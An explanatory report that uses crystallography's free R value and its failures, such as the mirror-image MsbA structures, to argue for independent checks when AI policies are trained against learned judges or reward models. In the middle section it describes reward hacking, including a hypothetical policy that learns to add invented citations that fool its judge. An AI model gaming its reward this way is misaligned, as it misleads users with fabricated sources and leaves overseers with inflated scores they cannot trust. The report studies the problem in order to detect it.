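# Independent checks on outputs overfit to a learned judge: lessons from crystallography for AI training

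## Fitting a score too closely, in crystals and in AI training

Overfitting happens when a procedure for improving a score fits the score's errors as well as what the score is meant to measure. Protein crystallographers adjust a model of a molecule until it agrees with X-ray measurements, but a badly wrong model can also reach respectable agreement. AI developers face a similar problem when they train one system to score highly with another trained system, because the second system's scores contain errors that training can exploit. The remedy in both fields is an independent check, meaning a test based on information that nobody used, directly or indirectly, to produce the thing being tested. Crystallographers have debated such checks since around 1990, so this report discusses their work first.

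### From a crystal to an atomic model

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and most of the known shapes come from X-ray crystallography. The crystallographer grows a crystal in which many copies of the molecule sit in the same repeating arrangement, then places it in an X-ray beam. The electrons in the crystal scatter the beam into a pattern of spots, called reflections, and a detector records how intense each one is. A map of the electrons requires two numbers for every reflection, according to RCSB PDB's *Crystallographic Structure Factors and Electron Density, Resolution, and R-value*, a guide from one of the organisations behind the public archive of protein structures. One is the amplitude of the scattered wave, which follows from the intensity (it is proportional to the square root). The other is the phase, the wave's position in its cycle, and the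 detector does not record it. The electron density at a point (x, y, z) is

ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F| exp(iα) exp[−2πi(hx + ky + lz)]

where V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, the sum runs over all reflections, h, k and l label each reflection, |F| is its amplitude and α its phase. Without the α's there is no map.

The missing phases matter more than the amplitudes that the detector records. *Introduction to phasing* (Taylor, 2010) reproduces a demonstration in which combining the amplitudes from a picture of a duck with the phases from a picture of a cat produces a picture of a cat. Crystallographers get their first phases from heavy atoms added to the crystal, from atoms that scatter certain wavelengths unusually, or from a similar protein whose structure is already known. They build atoms into the resulting map, compute better phases from those atoms, draw a new map and correct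 the atoms again. A wrong model therefore contributes its own phases to the map used to correct it.

In refinement, a computer adjusts the atomic model to agree better with the diffraction data. Researchers alternate this with corrections by hand, because the automatic procedure can get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best. Each atom usually has four adjustable numbers, three for its position and one, the B factor, for how far it is smeared out in space. Wlodawer, Minor and colleagues (2013), in *Protein crystallography for aspiring crystallographers*, put the total at about 6,000 for a fairly small protein of 20 kilodaltons. They also note that the B factor can absorb effects unrelated to an atom's motion, such as experimental errors.

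Whether the data can support 6,000 parameters depends on the resolution, roughly the smallest separation at which two points in the map remain distinct. Crystallographers give it in ångströms (one ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and a smaller number means finer detail. Individual atoms are easy to see at 1 Å, but at 3 Å the map shows the rough course of the chain and the crystallographer has to infer the atoms. The number of reflections also falls steeply as resolution worsens. For one small DNA crystal, Wlodawer and colleagues drew a map from 75,122 reflections at 0.55 Å and another from 573 at 3 Å. Urzhumtsev, Afonine and Adams (2009), in *On the use of logarithmic scales for analysis of diffraction data*, surveyed more than 30,000 deposited structures and found typical ratios of about ten reflections per atom at 2 Å and four at 3 Å. With four parameters per atom, a typical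 3 Å structure has about one reflection per parameter.

Crystallographers make up the shortfall with restraints, which are terms in the refinement that pull the model towards expected geometry, such as normal bond lengths. *Improved chemistry restraints for crystallographic refinement* compares them to a Bayesian prior, which describes what one believed before seeing the data, and treats them as additional observations. At low resolution, the ratio of observations to parameters stays very small even with chemical restraints, and *REFMAC5 for the refinement of macromolecular crystal structures*, which describes a widely used refinement program, rates the danger of overfitting as very high. Tightening the restraints further makes the model reflect the expected geometry more than the experiment.

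### The R value, and how to lower it

The traditional measure of success is the R value, the relative disagreement between the measured amplitudes and those that the model implies:

R = Σ | |Fobs| − k|Fcalc| | / Σ |Fobs|

Fobs stands for the measured values, Fcalc for the calculated ones, and k puts the two on the same scale. If three reflections have measured amplitudes of 100, 50 and 20, and a model gives 90, 55 and 25, the differences add up to 20, the measurements add up to 170, and R is about 0.12. A perfect fit would give 0. A model with atoms placed at random gives about 0.63, and RCSB PDB puts the typical published value at about 0.20.

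Kleywegt's *Model versus experimental data* (2006) explains that crystallographers can reduce R "essentially arbitrarily" by adding parameters, discarding observations or loosening restraints. An R below 0.25 is therefore not a sign that a model is essentially correct, though crystallographers took it as one for years. *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual for the refinement program Xplor-NIH, makes the same point about parameters and adds that the extra fit need not put any new information into the model.

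Adding parameters to a model cannot raise the lowest attainable sum of squared differences, the close relative of R that least-squares refinement minimizes. The smaller model is a special case of the larger one, with the extra parameters held at fixed values, so the larger model can always fit at least as well. The extra parameters can lower the misfit even if they correspond to nothing in the crystal, because they can still fit noise.

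Overfitting is easiest to quantify in a linear model with p parameters, fitted to n measurements whose noise has variance σ². If the form of the model is right, the expected sum of squared misfits is σ²(n − p) on the fitted measurements and σ²(n + p) on a fresh set of n measurements taken under the same conditions. With 6,000 measurements and 3,000 parameters, the expected mean squared misfit is therefore half the noise variance on the old data and one and a half times the noise variance on the new data. Each further parameter widens that gap while making the fit look better. Protein refinement is not linear, and restraints reduce the effective number of parameters, so the exact figures do not carry over, but the direction of the effect does.

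Kleywegt's example of an excessive model gives every atom an occupancy (the fraction of the crystal's copies in which the atom is present) and six numbers for its smearing instead of one, which makes ten parameters per atom. The 20-kilodalton protein would then have about 15,000 parameters instead of about 6,000, fitted to roughly 6,000 reflections at 3 Å, so R would fall substantially.

### Weak and strong criteria

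In 1995 Kleywegt and his colleague Alwyn Jones deliberately traced a protein chain backwards through its density map, which produces a nonsensical structure, and refined the result. *On vital aid* (Kleywegt, 2009) reports that the R value and the bond lengths both looked acceptable. Refinement had optimized both quantities, so their good values could not be used to check whether the chain ran the right way.

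The same article sets out a distinction that Kleywegt and Jones had drawn in the mid-1990s. A criterion is "weak" if it compares a model with the data or the prior knowledge that went into building it. A model has to pass such tests, but passing shows only that somebody carried out the building competently. A criterion is "strong", or orthogonal, if it compares the model with information that played no part in the building, directly or indirectly. Kleywegt lists three sources of such information:

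- general knowledge about proteins that the refinement program did not impose
- observations of the same protein that the builder left unused, such as reflections set aside in advance (the basis of the free R value) or measurements of how mutations affect an enzyme
- new experiments that test what the model predicts

Failing a weak test is still informative. Kleywegt mentions two structures published in 2004 whose builders had the wrong X-ray wavelength and therefore the wrong dimensions for the crystal's repeating unit. The geometry looked reasonable, probably because of tight restraints. But R for one of them was above 0.3 at a resolution of 1.6 Å, far too high for data that good, and it dropped by about 0.1 after refinement with the right dimensions. R revealed the error because refinement had been unable to hide it, but an R of 0.2 would have been little evidence that the structure was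 right.

A dispute over RuBisCO, the enzyme plants use to fix carbon dioxide, illustrates the use of strong criteria. Around 1990 there were two models of its small subunit. A group in Los Angeles had traced the chain essentially backwards, and a group in Uppsala had traced it correctly. Some of the Uppsala group's arguments did not depend on a refined model and relied on features that no refinement program had been optimizing. In the Uppsala model, the heavy atoms used for phasing sat next to chemically plausible partners, and the subunit had a well-defined core of water-avoiding residues, as proteins generally do. Conserved residues lay where the small subunit meets the large one, and a stretch missing from the bacterial version fell in a loop, where a chain can lose a few residues without disturbing the rest.

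The word "indirectly" is the hard part of the definition. A crystallographer who refines ten models without the reserved reflections, then publishes the model that best agrees with them, has used those reflections indirectly. Leakage is any route by which information from a reserved check reaches what is being optimized. It can turn a strong criterion into a weak one even when the formula stays the same.

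### Training against a learned judge

AI training of the kind at issue here also has something to adjust and a score to improve. The policy is the AI model in training, seen as the thing that produces outputs. The learned judge is a second trained model that scores them. Some judges are language models that a developer has prompted to grade answers. Others are reward models, which developers commonly train on pairs of answers that human raters have compared. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and its training makes the formula

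P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(A) − r(B))])

match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The judge thus starts out as a fit to data, with mistakes of its own, before any policy trains against it.

In each round of training, the developer draws a batch of prompts, the policy writes several answers to each, and the judge scores every answer. An algorithm then changes the policy's weights so that answers scoring above the average for their prompt become more probable and the others less so. After thousands of rounds, the policy routinely produces the kind of answer that scores well. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the policy's starting point. The penalty works somewhat like restraints, but it is a poorer source of knowledge because it reflects only how the policy behaved before, whereas a restraint on a bond length is based on careful measurements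 of other molecules.

Training optimizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising that score without the improvement it is supposed to measure. This can happen without the policy or anyone else intending to deceive, because selecting for a high proxy reward is enough to cause it, even in the simplest form of optimization.

In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the top one, without changing any weights. Suppose the judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error vary independently from answer to answer, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 answers then has an expected score of about 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. With 1,000 answers, the expected score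 is about 4.6, again split equally between quality and error. The score overstates the gain in quality by a factor of two, but quality still rises as n grows.

In the second case, one answer in 200 contains a trick that earns 10 extra points from the judge but is worth nothing to a reader. Among 16 answers, the trick appears about 8% of the time, and the expected quality of the winner falls only slightly, to about 1.15. Among 1,000 answers, it appears more than 99% of the time. The winner then comes from the handful of answers with the trick, and its expected quality falls below 0.8, while its score averages more than 11. Searching through more answers has therefore produced a winner that is worse on average but scores much higher. Whether a developer faces this case or the first one depends on the judge's largest errors. Average accuracy is a poor guide to those errors, because the flawed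 judge is exactly as good as the first one on 199 answers out of 200.

### What one can hold out

The R value on the fitted reflections and the proxy reward on the training prompts are both weak criteria in Kleywegt and Jones's sense. To get a stronger criterion, a developer has to hold back at least one of three things from training.

The easiest thing to hold out is a set of prompts that the developer never trains on. After training, the policy answers them and the same judge scores the answers. The developer can also hold out a reference judge, which is a second model or panel that scores outputs but doesn't supply the training reward. A third option is to hold out a source of evidence. If the judge learned from raters who read answers and said which they liked, the developer can get a different kind of evidence by running the program in an answer or looking up the work it cites.

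An invented example shows how much these differ. A policy answers history questions. The judge gives 5 points for a correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, plus 3 for any answer with a citation, because the raters it learned from tended to prefer answers with citations and seldom looked them up. Before training, 60% of the answers are correct and 10% have a citation. The developer trains on 1,000 prompts and reserves 200. The policy learns to put a citation in every answer, but most of the citations are invented and it gets no better at history. The reference judge comes from another company but learned from similar raters, and it gives 2 extra points for a citation instead of 3.

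| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts, training judge | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Reserved prompts, training judge | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Reserved prompts, reference judge | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Citations that exist in a library catalogue | 90% | 20% |
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% |

The policy's score rose as much on the reserved prompts as on the training prompts, which is usually a sign that a system has learned something general. The policy did learn something general, which is that inventing citations raises its score on every history question. Reserved prompts are useful because they would expose a policy that had memorized good answers to the 1,000 training questions. But the judge makes the same error on both sets, so comparing the two scores can't reveal it. More reserved prompts would only measure the inflated score more precisely. Kleywegt notes that in experiments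 generally, repetition averages out random errors but not systematic ones.

The reference judge does a little better. Its score rises by less than the training judge's, which might lead an attentive developer to ask why. But it still shows a large improvement where there was none, because the two judges, though built by different makers, were trained in much the same way. Only the check against the library catalogue reveals the problem, and that check doesn't involve judging whether the answers are good.

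Reserved reflections are a better check than reserved prompts, although both are random samples of the available material. The detector measured each reserved reflection separately, and the random error in it is largely its own, so fitting the noise in the other reflections does not help a model predict it. A judge's score on a new prompt contains no new measurement, because it is another output of the same function that the policy trained on.

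## The free R value: keeping back part of the data

Protein crystallographers started holding back some reflections in the 1990s, after journals had published several wrong structures with respectable R values. Richardson, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Model validation*, trace systematic checking of structures to around 1990 and to two prominent mistracings, in which the builders had followed the protein chain wrongly through the density map. Brändén and Jones (1990), in *Between objectivity and subjectivity*, warned readers of *Nature* that errors in protein structures can be hard to identify, and held crystallographers responsible for keeping wrong structures out of the literature. Kleywegt thinks the old rule of trusting any model with an R below 0.25 was probably sound at high resolution, where there are many reflections for every atom, but was unsafe at 3 Å.

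One of the high-profile errors was the Los Angeles group's backwards model of the small subunit of tobacco RuBisCO. Knight, Andersson and Brändén (1989), in *Reexamination of the three-dimensional structure of the small subunit of RuBisCO*, solved the spinach enzyme at 2.8 Å, using three heavy-atom derivatives for the phases and averaging the map over four copies of the molecule. The tobacco and spinach subunits share 75% of their sequence, and proteins that similar almost always fold alike. Both models had the same four strands and two helices, but the chain took a different route through them and ran in a different direction. Knight and colleagues concluded that one of the models had to be wrong.

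Such a mistake can survive refinement partly because a model with its helices and strands in roughly the right places already reproduces part of the diffraction pattern. Refinement can then shift the atoms to fit some of the rest.

### Wrong models built on purpose

The direction of a chain is easy to see in a sharp map but hard to see in a blurred one. Jones (2004) describes the clues in *Interactive electron-density map interpretation*, a review of his own map-reading programs. At high resolution, each link of the backbone has a small bump where an oxygen atom sticks out, and the spacing between the bumps and the side chains shows which way the chain runs. At low resolution the bumps smear out. The builder can still tell the direction of a helix if its side chains are visible, because they tilt towards the start of the chain, like the branches of a Christmas tree.

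Even a good map leaves some doubt at this level of detail. Jones's program automatically built helices and strands into an averaged map of a protein called P2 myelin, and it got both helices and ten of the eleven strands the right way round. Working out which amino acids belong where was harder. In an earlier test on the same kind of map, Jones and a colleague matched stretches of chain to the protein's known sequence by how well each amino acid fitted the density. They correctly placed 86% of the 15-residue stretches, 67% of the eight-residue stretches and 35% of the five-residue ones.

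P2 myelin also led Jones to the question of overfitting. The data were incomplete and went only to 2.8 Å, and the part of the crystal that its symmetry repeats held three copies of the molecule. Jones's group refined the model by simulated annealing, which shakes the atoms hard at first and then less and less, so that the model can escape from a poor solution. The three refined copies differed more than the experimental map justified. Refining them separately took three times as many parameters as refining one copy and imposing it on all three, and the extra parameters had produced differences that were probably not real. Jones and Kleywegt then began to study the effects of too much freedom in refinement.

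As part of that work, Jones and colleagues (1991), Kleywegt and Jones (1995, with the backwards chain described earlier), and Kleywegt and Brünger (1996) published tests with intentionally mistraced models. Kleywegt reports that such models refined to deceptively low R values. These experiments were clearer evidence than the real errors. In the RuBisCO dispute, the Uppsala group needed biochemical arguments to show which of two models was wrong. A deliberately mistraced model is already known to be wrong, so a good R value for it is evidence that R is unreliable. However, a chain running entirely backwards is about as wrong as a model can be, so the experiments show only that R can miss gross errors. A replacement for R would have to catch smaller errors too.

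### Brünger's procedure

Axel Brünger proposed the replacement in January 1992. Brünger (1992), in *Free R value*, borrowed it from statistics, where cross-validation means judging a fitted model by its predictions for data that played no part in the fitting. Brünger, Adams and Rice (2006), in *Cross validation*, describe the version that became standard. In practice it works as follows:

1. The crystallographer picks about 10% of the reflections at random and marks them as the test set. The other 90% are the working set.
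2. The refinement program adjusts the model to fit the working set only.
3. The program computes R on the working set. It then applies the same formula to the test set, and the result is the free R value.
4. If the crystallographer wants to make the model more elaborate, for instance by adding water molecules or letting several copies of a protein differ, the program refines the new version against the same working set. A lower R is to be expected whether or not the addition is real. A lower free R is evidence that it is.

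The test reflections have to be set aside before modelling begins, because Brünger's definition excludes them from modelling as well as refinement. A person who builds atoms into a map is also fitting the model to the data.

Dale Tronrud, who wrote a manual for refinement software, gives a simple way to find out whether a test set is clean. According to Tronrud, R and free R should be roughly equal before refinement starts, since the model has not yet fitted either set. The exception is a model that comes from a nearly identical crystal, for instance the same protein with a different drug bound to it. Somebody has already refined that model against nearly the same reflections, so its R should be lower on the ones used then than on the ones reserved then. If the two values are equal, the new test set contains reflections that the old refinement fitted. The crystallographer then has to go back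 and reserve exactly the reflections that the original refinement reserved. (Symmetry between copies of a molecule can also carry information from the working set to the test set.)

Brünger's main evidence was that free R correlated strongly with phase accuracy in the examples he examined. The detector does not record phases, so a crystallographer usually has no good direct measure of how accurate a model's phases are. Free R uses only amplitudes, but there is reason to expect the correlation, because the positions of the atoms determine both the amplitude and the phase of every reflection. It is hard to predict amplitudes that were not used in fitting unless the atoms are close to their correct positions. The correlation is still an empirical finding about a set of examples, and a model could in principle depart from it.

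An experiment on penicillopepsin, an enzyme from a mould, shows the difference between the two statistics more directly. Brünger, Adams and Rice started with a 1.8 Å structure whose atomic positions were known, from several independent refinements, to have an error of about 0.2 Å. They removed the water molecules, reset the smearing of all atoms to one value, discarded the finest-detail reflections and refined the model again. They repeated this with more and more of the fine detail missing, each time holding back 10% of the remaining reflections. They could then measure how far the atoms had strayed by comparing each model with the 1.8 Å structure.

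As the resolution got worse, the atoms moved further from their correct positions, yet R improved. The same number of atoms had fewer reflections to fit, which made the fit easier but less informative. Two standard formulas for estimating the error in atomic positions also failed when the researchers applied them to all the data, because the data included reflections that the model had already fitted. The estimates hardly changed with resolution, even as the errors grew. When the researchers applied the same formulas to the test reflections alone, the estimates were close to the actual errors and rose with them.

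### What counts as a good value

Brünger suggested treating any model with a free R above 0.40 with caution. This threshold is coarse because the free R of a sound model depends on resolution. Proteopedia's *Free R* gives a median of 0.21 for structures at 1.5 Å, 0.24 at 2 Å, 0.28 at 3 Å and 0.31 at about 4 Å. At 1.5 Å, the worst quarter of structures starts just above 0.23, so a model with a free R of 0.35 would be under Brünger's threshold but far worse than is typical at that resolution. Proteopedia's rule of thumb for resolutions of 2 Å or better is that the free R should exceed a tenth of the resolution in Å by no more than 0.05.

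In October 2011 the public archive held 182 X-ray structures with a free R of 0.37 or more. Proteopedia considers serious errors likely in most of the 45 that had a resolution of 3 Å or better. The oddest entry on its list has an R of 0.428 and a free R of 0.444 at a resolution of 0.94 Å, where individual atoms should be clearly visible.

That entry also shows why the gap between free R and R is not enough on its own to measure quality. The gap partly measures overfitting, since a change that lowers R but leaves free R where it was has probably fitted noise. Kleywegt therefore advises that the gap should be small, or that the ratio of free R to R should be close to one. But a small gap means only that the model fits the reflections kept back about as well as those used in refinement. In the 0.94 Å entry the gap is 0.016 and the ratio 1.04, which would be excellent for a model that fitted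 the data, but this model fits both sets of reflections poorly.

The ratio should not be exactly one either. Ian Tickle and colleagues worked out what to expect at the end of a refinement if the only errors are random and independent of each other, and Gao, Thorn and Thorn (2023), in *Errors in structural biology are not the exception*, give the formula:

free R / R = √[(1 + aN/f) / (1 − aN/f)]

Here N is the number of atoms, f is the number of reflections, and a is the number of independent parameters per atom after allowing for restraints. In the earlier result for linear models, the expected squared misfit was proportional to n − p on the fitted data and to n + p on fresh data. Replacing n with f and p with aN, then taking the square root of the ratio, gives Tickle's expression.

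A typical 2 Å structure has about ten reflections per atom. If restraints leave two independent parameters per atom, the expected ratio of free R to R is √(1.2/0.8), or 1.22, so a model with an R of 0.20 should have a free R of about 0.245, close to Proteopedia's median. At 3 Å, with four reflections per atom, two parameters give a ratio of 1.73, and tighter restraints that leave one parameter reduce it to 1.29. Without restraints, each atom would have four parameters for its four reflections, the denominator would be zero, and the model could fit the working set perfectly without being able to predict the reflections kept back.

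A crystallographer who finds a ratio near one in an ordinary 2 Å structure should therefore check whether the test set is contaminated or the model is too crude to fit the data. Gao and colleagues plotted the ratios for structures across the archive and found both over-refined and under-refined models, especially at medium and low resolution.

The weak point of the formula is *a*, which nobody can count exactly, because a restraint removes some fraction of a parameter. The older Hamilton test, from 1965, has the same difficulty. It reserves no data and checks whether R has fallen by more than expected from the number of parameters added. Kleywegt says the test can be informative in protein work, but that restraints make the number of degrees of freedom hard to estimate. Free R needs no such estimate. A crystallographer can compare two versions of a model on the test set without knowing how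 many parameters either effectively has. *Phenix*, a widely used software package, comes with a warning based on that comparison. *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons* (2019) explains that if free R goes up while R goes down, the model may have the wrong kind of parameters, or the refinement strategy may need changing.

### How quickly crystallographers took it up

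Counts by Proteopedia, which run to October 2011, show how the share of X-ray structures with a free R value grew.

| Years of deposit | Share with free R | Structures with free R | Structures without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1990 | 0% | 0 | 666 |
| 1991 to 1995 | 11% | 357 | 2,852 |
| 1996 to 2000 | 79% | 6,974 | 1,858 |
| 2001 to 2005 | 98.2% | 18,180 | 342 |
| 2006 to October 2011 | 99.5% | 35,428 | 190 |

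Most crystallographers ignored the proposal for a few years, and then nearly all adopted it within about a decade. The archive grew so fast in the meantime that structures without a free R made up only 8.8% of the total by 2011. These figures measure how many depositors reported the statistic, not how many kept the test set out of refinement.

Crystallographers use free R for more than grading finished structures. Kleywegt's *Introduction* (2006) to the validation of protein models recommends it for signalling major errors, preventing overfitting and following the progress of rebuilding and refinement. Following progress means checking free R many times before the model is finished, and some crystallographers also use it to choose the weights of their restraints. Each decision based on free R passes a little information from the test set to the model.

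### Small test sets and complete cross-validation

Free R is an estimate from a sample, so it depends partly on which reflections happened to land in the test set. Its standard deviation is approximately

free R / √n

where n is the number of test reflections. This is what one would expect for an average of n misfits that vary by about as much as their own mean. A free R of 0.25 on 1,000 reflections has a standard deviation of about 0.008. On 100 reflections it is 0.025, which is as large as the difference between the median structure at 2 Å and one in the worst quarter. Phenix users typically reserve about 2,000 reflections, which brings it down to less than 0.006.

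The sampling error in the free R value matters most when comparing a structure with a threshold or with other structures. It matters less when comparing two versions of one model on the same test set. If the set happens to contain many badly measured reflections, they raise the free R value of both versions, and much of the error cancels in the difference.

It is easy to set aside a large test set from 50,000 reflections, but the small protein in the previous section had only about 6,000 at 3 Å, and about as many parameters. Reserving 10% gives a test set of 600 reflections, so a free R of 0.28 would have a standard deviation of about 0.011. It also takes 600 measurements away from a refinement that already had too few. Reserving more would make the free R more precise but the model worse.

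*A trimethoprim derivative impedes antibiotic resistance evolution* (2021) describes this problem in a study of normal and mutant forms of DHFR, the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The researchers had reserved 5% of the reflections, 763 for the normal enzyme and 512 for the mutant, and judged these too few to keep free R stable during refinement. The usual remedy is a larger test set, but their data were already incomplete at high resolution and weaker in some directions than others. They worried that removing more reflections would blur the maps they needed for placing atoms and water molecules.

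They used complete cross-validation. The software had already divided the reflections into 20 subsets of 5% each. In complete cross-validation, the crystallographer refines the model once for each subset, leaving that subset out. Every reflection is then in the test set exactly once, and a single R value, Rcomplete, pools the misfits from all the omitted subsets. For the normal DHFR, the pool would be about 15,000 reflections instead of 763. If the misfits were independent, the standard deviation of a value near 0.25 would fall from 0.009 to 0.002. The researchers also used the same subsets for both forms of the enzyme, following Tronrud's rule about closely related crystals.

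Gruene (2020), in *Complete Cross Validation in Crystallography*, argues that crystallographers should have done this from the start. Brünger had described free R as a compromise between complete cross-validation and what the computers of the time could manage. Twenty refinements took a lot of computer time in 1992 but are now routine for most proteins. Gruene adds that Rcomplete errs in the opposite direction from R, so the true value lies halfway between them. This also agrees approximately with the linear case, where n − p and n + p average to n. The agreement isn't exact because R adds up absolute misfits, while the linear result is about squared ones.

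Tickle conjectured that a subset of reflections can still be left out once a model is finished, even though all of them helped position its atoms, provided that each refinement runs until it converges. The atoms would then end up where the remaining reflections and the restraints put them, wherever they started. Gruene cites experiments with a colleague, Jens Lübben, that support the conjecture. He also warns against the popular precaution of moving the atoms at random before each run to remove the influence of the omitted data. If the atoms return to the same solution, moving them has achieved nothing, but different runs may instead converge to different solutions, in which case the pooled R value does not describe any single structure.

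The conjecture applies only to what refinement can undo, and refinement cannot undo every choice in a model. A crystallographer might add a water molecule because of a peak in the map that is actually noise from a few dozen reflections. Leaving those reflections out later will let the molecule move slightly but will not remove it, and the decision to add it used the data that are now supposed to test it. Reserving a test set from the start avoids this problem. For a small data set, the choice is therefore between a noisy test that covers the human decisions and a steadier one that covers mainly the refinement.

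### One number for a whole molecule

Free R and Rcomplete both sum over reflections, and every atom in the crystal contributes to every reflection, so a mistake in one small region changes the total very little. The 20-kilodalton protein has about 1,500 atoms, and misplacing ten of them could easily change either value by less than a sampling error of 0.01. Gao and colleagues, who drew on a systematic review of coronavirus structures from the COVID-19 pandemic, say that free R does not guarantee a model without errors. Those structures were produced in a hurry, and although their R values were about as good as those in the rest of the archive, the reviewers found errors in many of them.

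Some local errors show up when one compares the model with the map region by region. Jones and colleagues introduced a statistic for this in 1991, the real-space R value. It takes the density computed from the model, ρc, and a density that incorporates the experimental data, ρo, and sums over the grid points around a chosen group of atoms:

real-space R = Σ |ρo − ρc| / Σ |ρo + ρc|

A crystallographer can compute it for each amino acid and look at the worst ones. But the comparison is less independent than free R, because the phases for ρo often come partly from the model. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the smearing of every atom in a drug-like molecule is set to 20 Å², while the viral enzyme around it has values near 50 Å². The mismatch is visible in a map of the differences between the data and the model.

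Other errors barely affect how well a model fits the data. In a structure of another viral enzyme, the depositors had placed a magnesium ion with its neighbours in a tetrahedron. Magnesium normally has six neighbours in an octahedron, and the bonds in the model gave it a valence of 0.5 instead of 2. A program that checks the chemistry of metal sites flagged both problems, and Gao and colleagues think a water molecule is more plausible. A magnesium ion and a water molecule each have ten electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost identically, and swapping them barely changes the calculated value of any reflection in the working set or the test set.

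## Two wrong structures that free R did not stop: MsbA and C3b

Journals still published wrong structures after free R became standard. The structures of MsbA, a bacterial transport protein, were wrong because of a mistake in a computer program, and the researchers' refinement method then weakened free R as a check. For C3b, an immune system protein, a US government office found that a researcher had falsified or fabricated both the structure and the diffraction data that should have tested it.

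### A mirror-image map

MsbA sits in the membrane of bacteria and moves fatty molecules across it. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group published three structures of MsbA from different bacteria and two of another transporter, EmrE. All five were wrong, and the group retracted the papers in 2006 and 2007. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) uses the published papers and experiments with data from other proteins to work out how this could have happened.

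The mistake came early, when the group was obtaining its phases. Every reflection (h, k, l) has a partner (−h, −k, −l) on the opposite side of the diffraction pattern, and the two normally have equal amplitudes. Chang's group had soaked osmium, mercury or arsenic compounds into its crystals, and such heavy atoms can make the two slightly unequal. The difference

|F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|

helps to determine the phases, and its sign distinguishes the molecule from its mirror image. The group converted its measured intensities to amplitudes with a program written in its own laboratory. The program swapped the two partners, so every difference had the wrong sign.

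Data with the wrong signs give a meaningless map if the heavy atoms are in their correct positions. But the software that locates the heavy atoms cannot distinguish their arrangement from its mirror image, so crystallographers try both and keep whichever gives a readable map. When the signs are reversed, the mirror-image arrangement gives the readable map, which shows the mirror image of the protein.

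Jeffrey tested this by reversing the signs in the data for two proteins whose structures were already known. The statistics that crystallographers normally watch at this stage did not reveal the reversal. At 1.8 Å, a standard measure of phase quality was 73.5% with the correct signs and 73.6% with the reversed ones. At 3.8 Å, the figures were 64.8% and 64.3%.

In a sharper map, checking the chemistry would have revealed the mirror-image error. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids, which form right-handed helices, and in a mirror-image map the helices are left-handed. In Jeffrey's 1.8 Å example, only mirror-image amino acids fitted the reversed map. At 3.8 Å the direction of the helices was still visible, but when he redrew the map at 4.5 Å, the resolution of the first MsbA structure, it became very hard to tell.

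Chang's group therefore built normal right-handed helices into a map of left-handed ones. At low resolution a helix looks like a rod, so the model overlapped the map well enough to look reasonable. The map was also broken in the loops between helices, and the group connected some helices in the wrong order. Together, these errors put nearly every atom in the wrong place.

### How free R came down

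At first, free R was high enough to suggest a problem. The group's ordinary model of MsbA from the bacterium *E. coli* had an R of 0.38 and a free R of 0.45, well above Brünger's threshold of 0.40. According to Jeffrey, structures in the archive with resolutions between 4.0 and 4.5 Å had an average free R of 0.33 at the end of 2007, and the highest was 0.45.

The group attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal. If a molecule takes up slightly different positions in different parts of a crystal, a single set of atoms cannot describe it well, and a collection of models may do better. The group therefore refined 16 copies of the whole model simultaneously, letting them overlap without interacting, and compared their combined diffraction with the data. R fell to 0.27 and free R to 0.38, which is below Brünger's threshold.

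This multiplied the number of adjustable positions by 16 without adding any data. The number of reflections falls roughly with the cube of the resolution, so a structure with the typical four reflections per atom at 3 Å would have little more than one at 4.5 Å. With 16 copies, there is about one reflection for every 13 atoms. Restraints reduced the effective freedom somewhat, but the gap between R and free R still grew from 0.07 to 0.11, as expected with overfitting.

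Overfitting should not help a model predict reflections kept out of refinement, so the fall in free R needs another explanation. Jeffrey's is that the 16 copies did describe the data better, because their atoms could move away from the positions in the single model, which were wrong. The blurring probably helped as well, since spreading atoms over several positions can reduce the average error by avoiding large errors in any one place.

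The previous section gave a lower free R as evidence that detail added to a model is real. Here it was evidence that 16 wrong models predicted the test reflections better than one wrong model did. It could not show that disorder in the crystal was the reason, and the group had not considered that the structure might be wrong.

### How repeated molecules connect the two sets

The second weakness was the choice of test reflections. The repeating unit of the *E. coli* crystal contained eight copies of MsbA. Crystallographers call a relation between such copies noncrystallographic symmetry, because it is not part of the symmetry of the whole crystal. The group picked its test reflections at random, which is a poor method for such a crystal.

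Suppose a crystal's repeating unit contains two copies of a molecule, and half a turn swaps them. The pair's diffraction pattern then also looks the same after half a turn, so a strong reflection has a strong counterpart on the other side of the axis. (The counterpart usually falls between measured reflections, so the nearest measured one is similar rather than identical.) Suppose A and B are two such reflections, each with a measured amplitude of 80, and the random draw puts A in the working set and B in the test set.

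A wrong model with the same arrangement of two copies gives 60 for both A and B. Refinement shifts the atoms until the value for A reaches 75. If restraints keep the two copies alike, the value for B also rises to about 75. The misfit of B drops from 20 to about 5, although the program never used B and the atoms may be no closer to their true positions. With a 10% test set, the counterpart of a test reflection is in the working set nine times out of ten. With more copies in the crystal, a reflection can have several counterparts.

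A rotation doesn't change a reflection's distance from the centre of the pattern, and that distance determines the reflection's resolution, so A and B have the same resolution. If the crystallographer divides the reflections into thin shells by resolution and reserves whole shells, A and B are always in the same set.

Shells help but are not enough, because reflections also resemble their immediate neighbours. They do so because the molecules fill only part of the crystal and the rest is mostly disordered liquid, so the pattern contains more reflections than are needed to describe the molecules. A test reflection at the edge of its shell can therefore resemble a close neighbour in the working set. Fabiola, Korostelev and Chapman (2006), in *Bias in cross-validated free R factors*, dealt with this by also excluding from refinement a margin of reflections on either side of each test shell.

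Fabiola and colleagues measured the bias by comparing free R with and without such related reflections in the working set. For two proteins without repeated copies, removing the related reflections raised free R by about half a percentage point. For adeno-associated virus, whose crystal has 180-fold noncrystallographic symmetry, free R rose from 0.339 to 0.370. R was 0.336, so the gap between R and free R, which had looked negligible, was at least ten times as large as it had seemed. They admit that many crystallographers, including one of the team, had taken the small gaps in virus structures as a sign of little overfitting.

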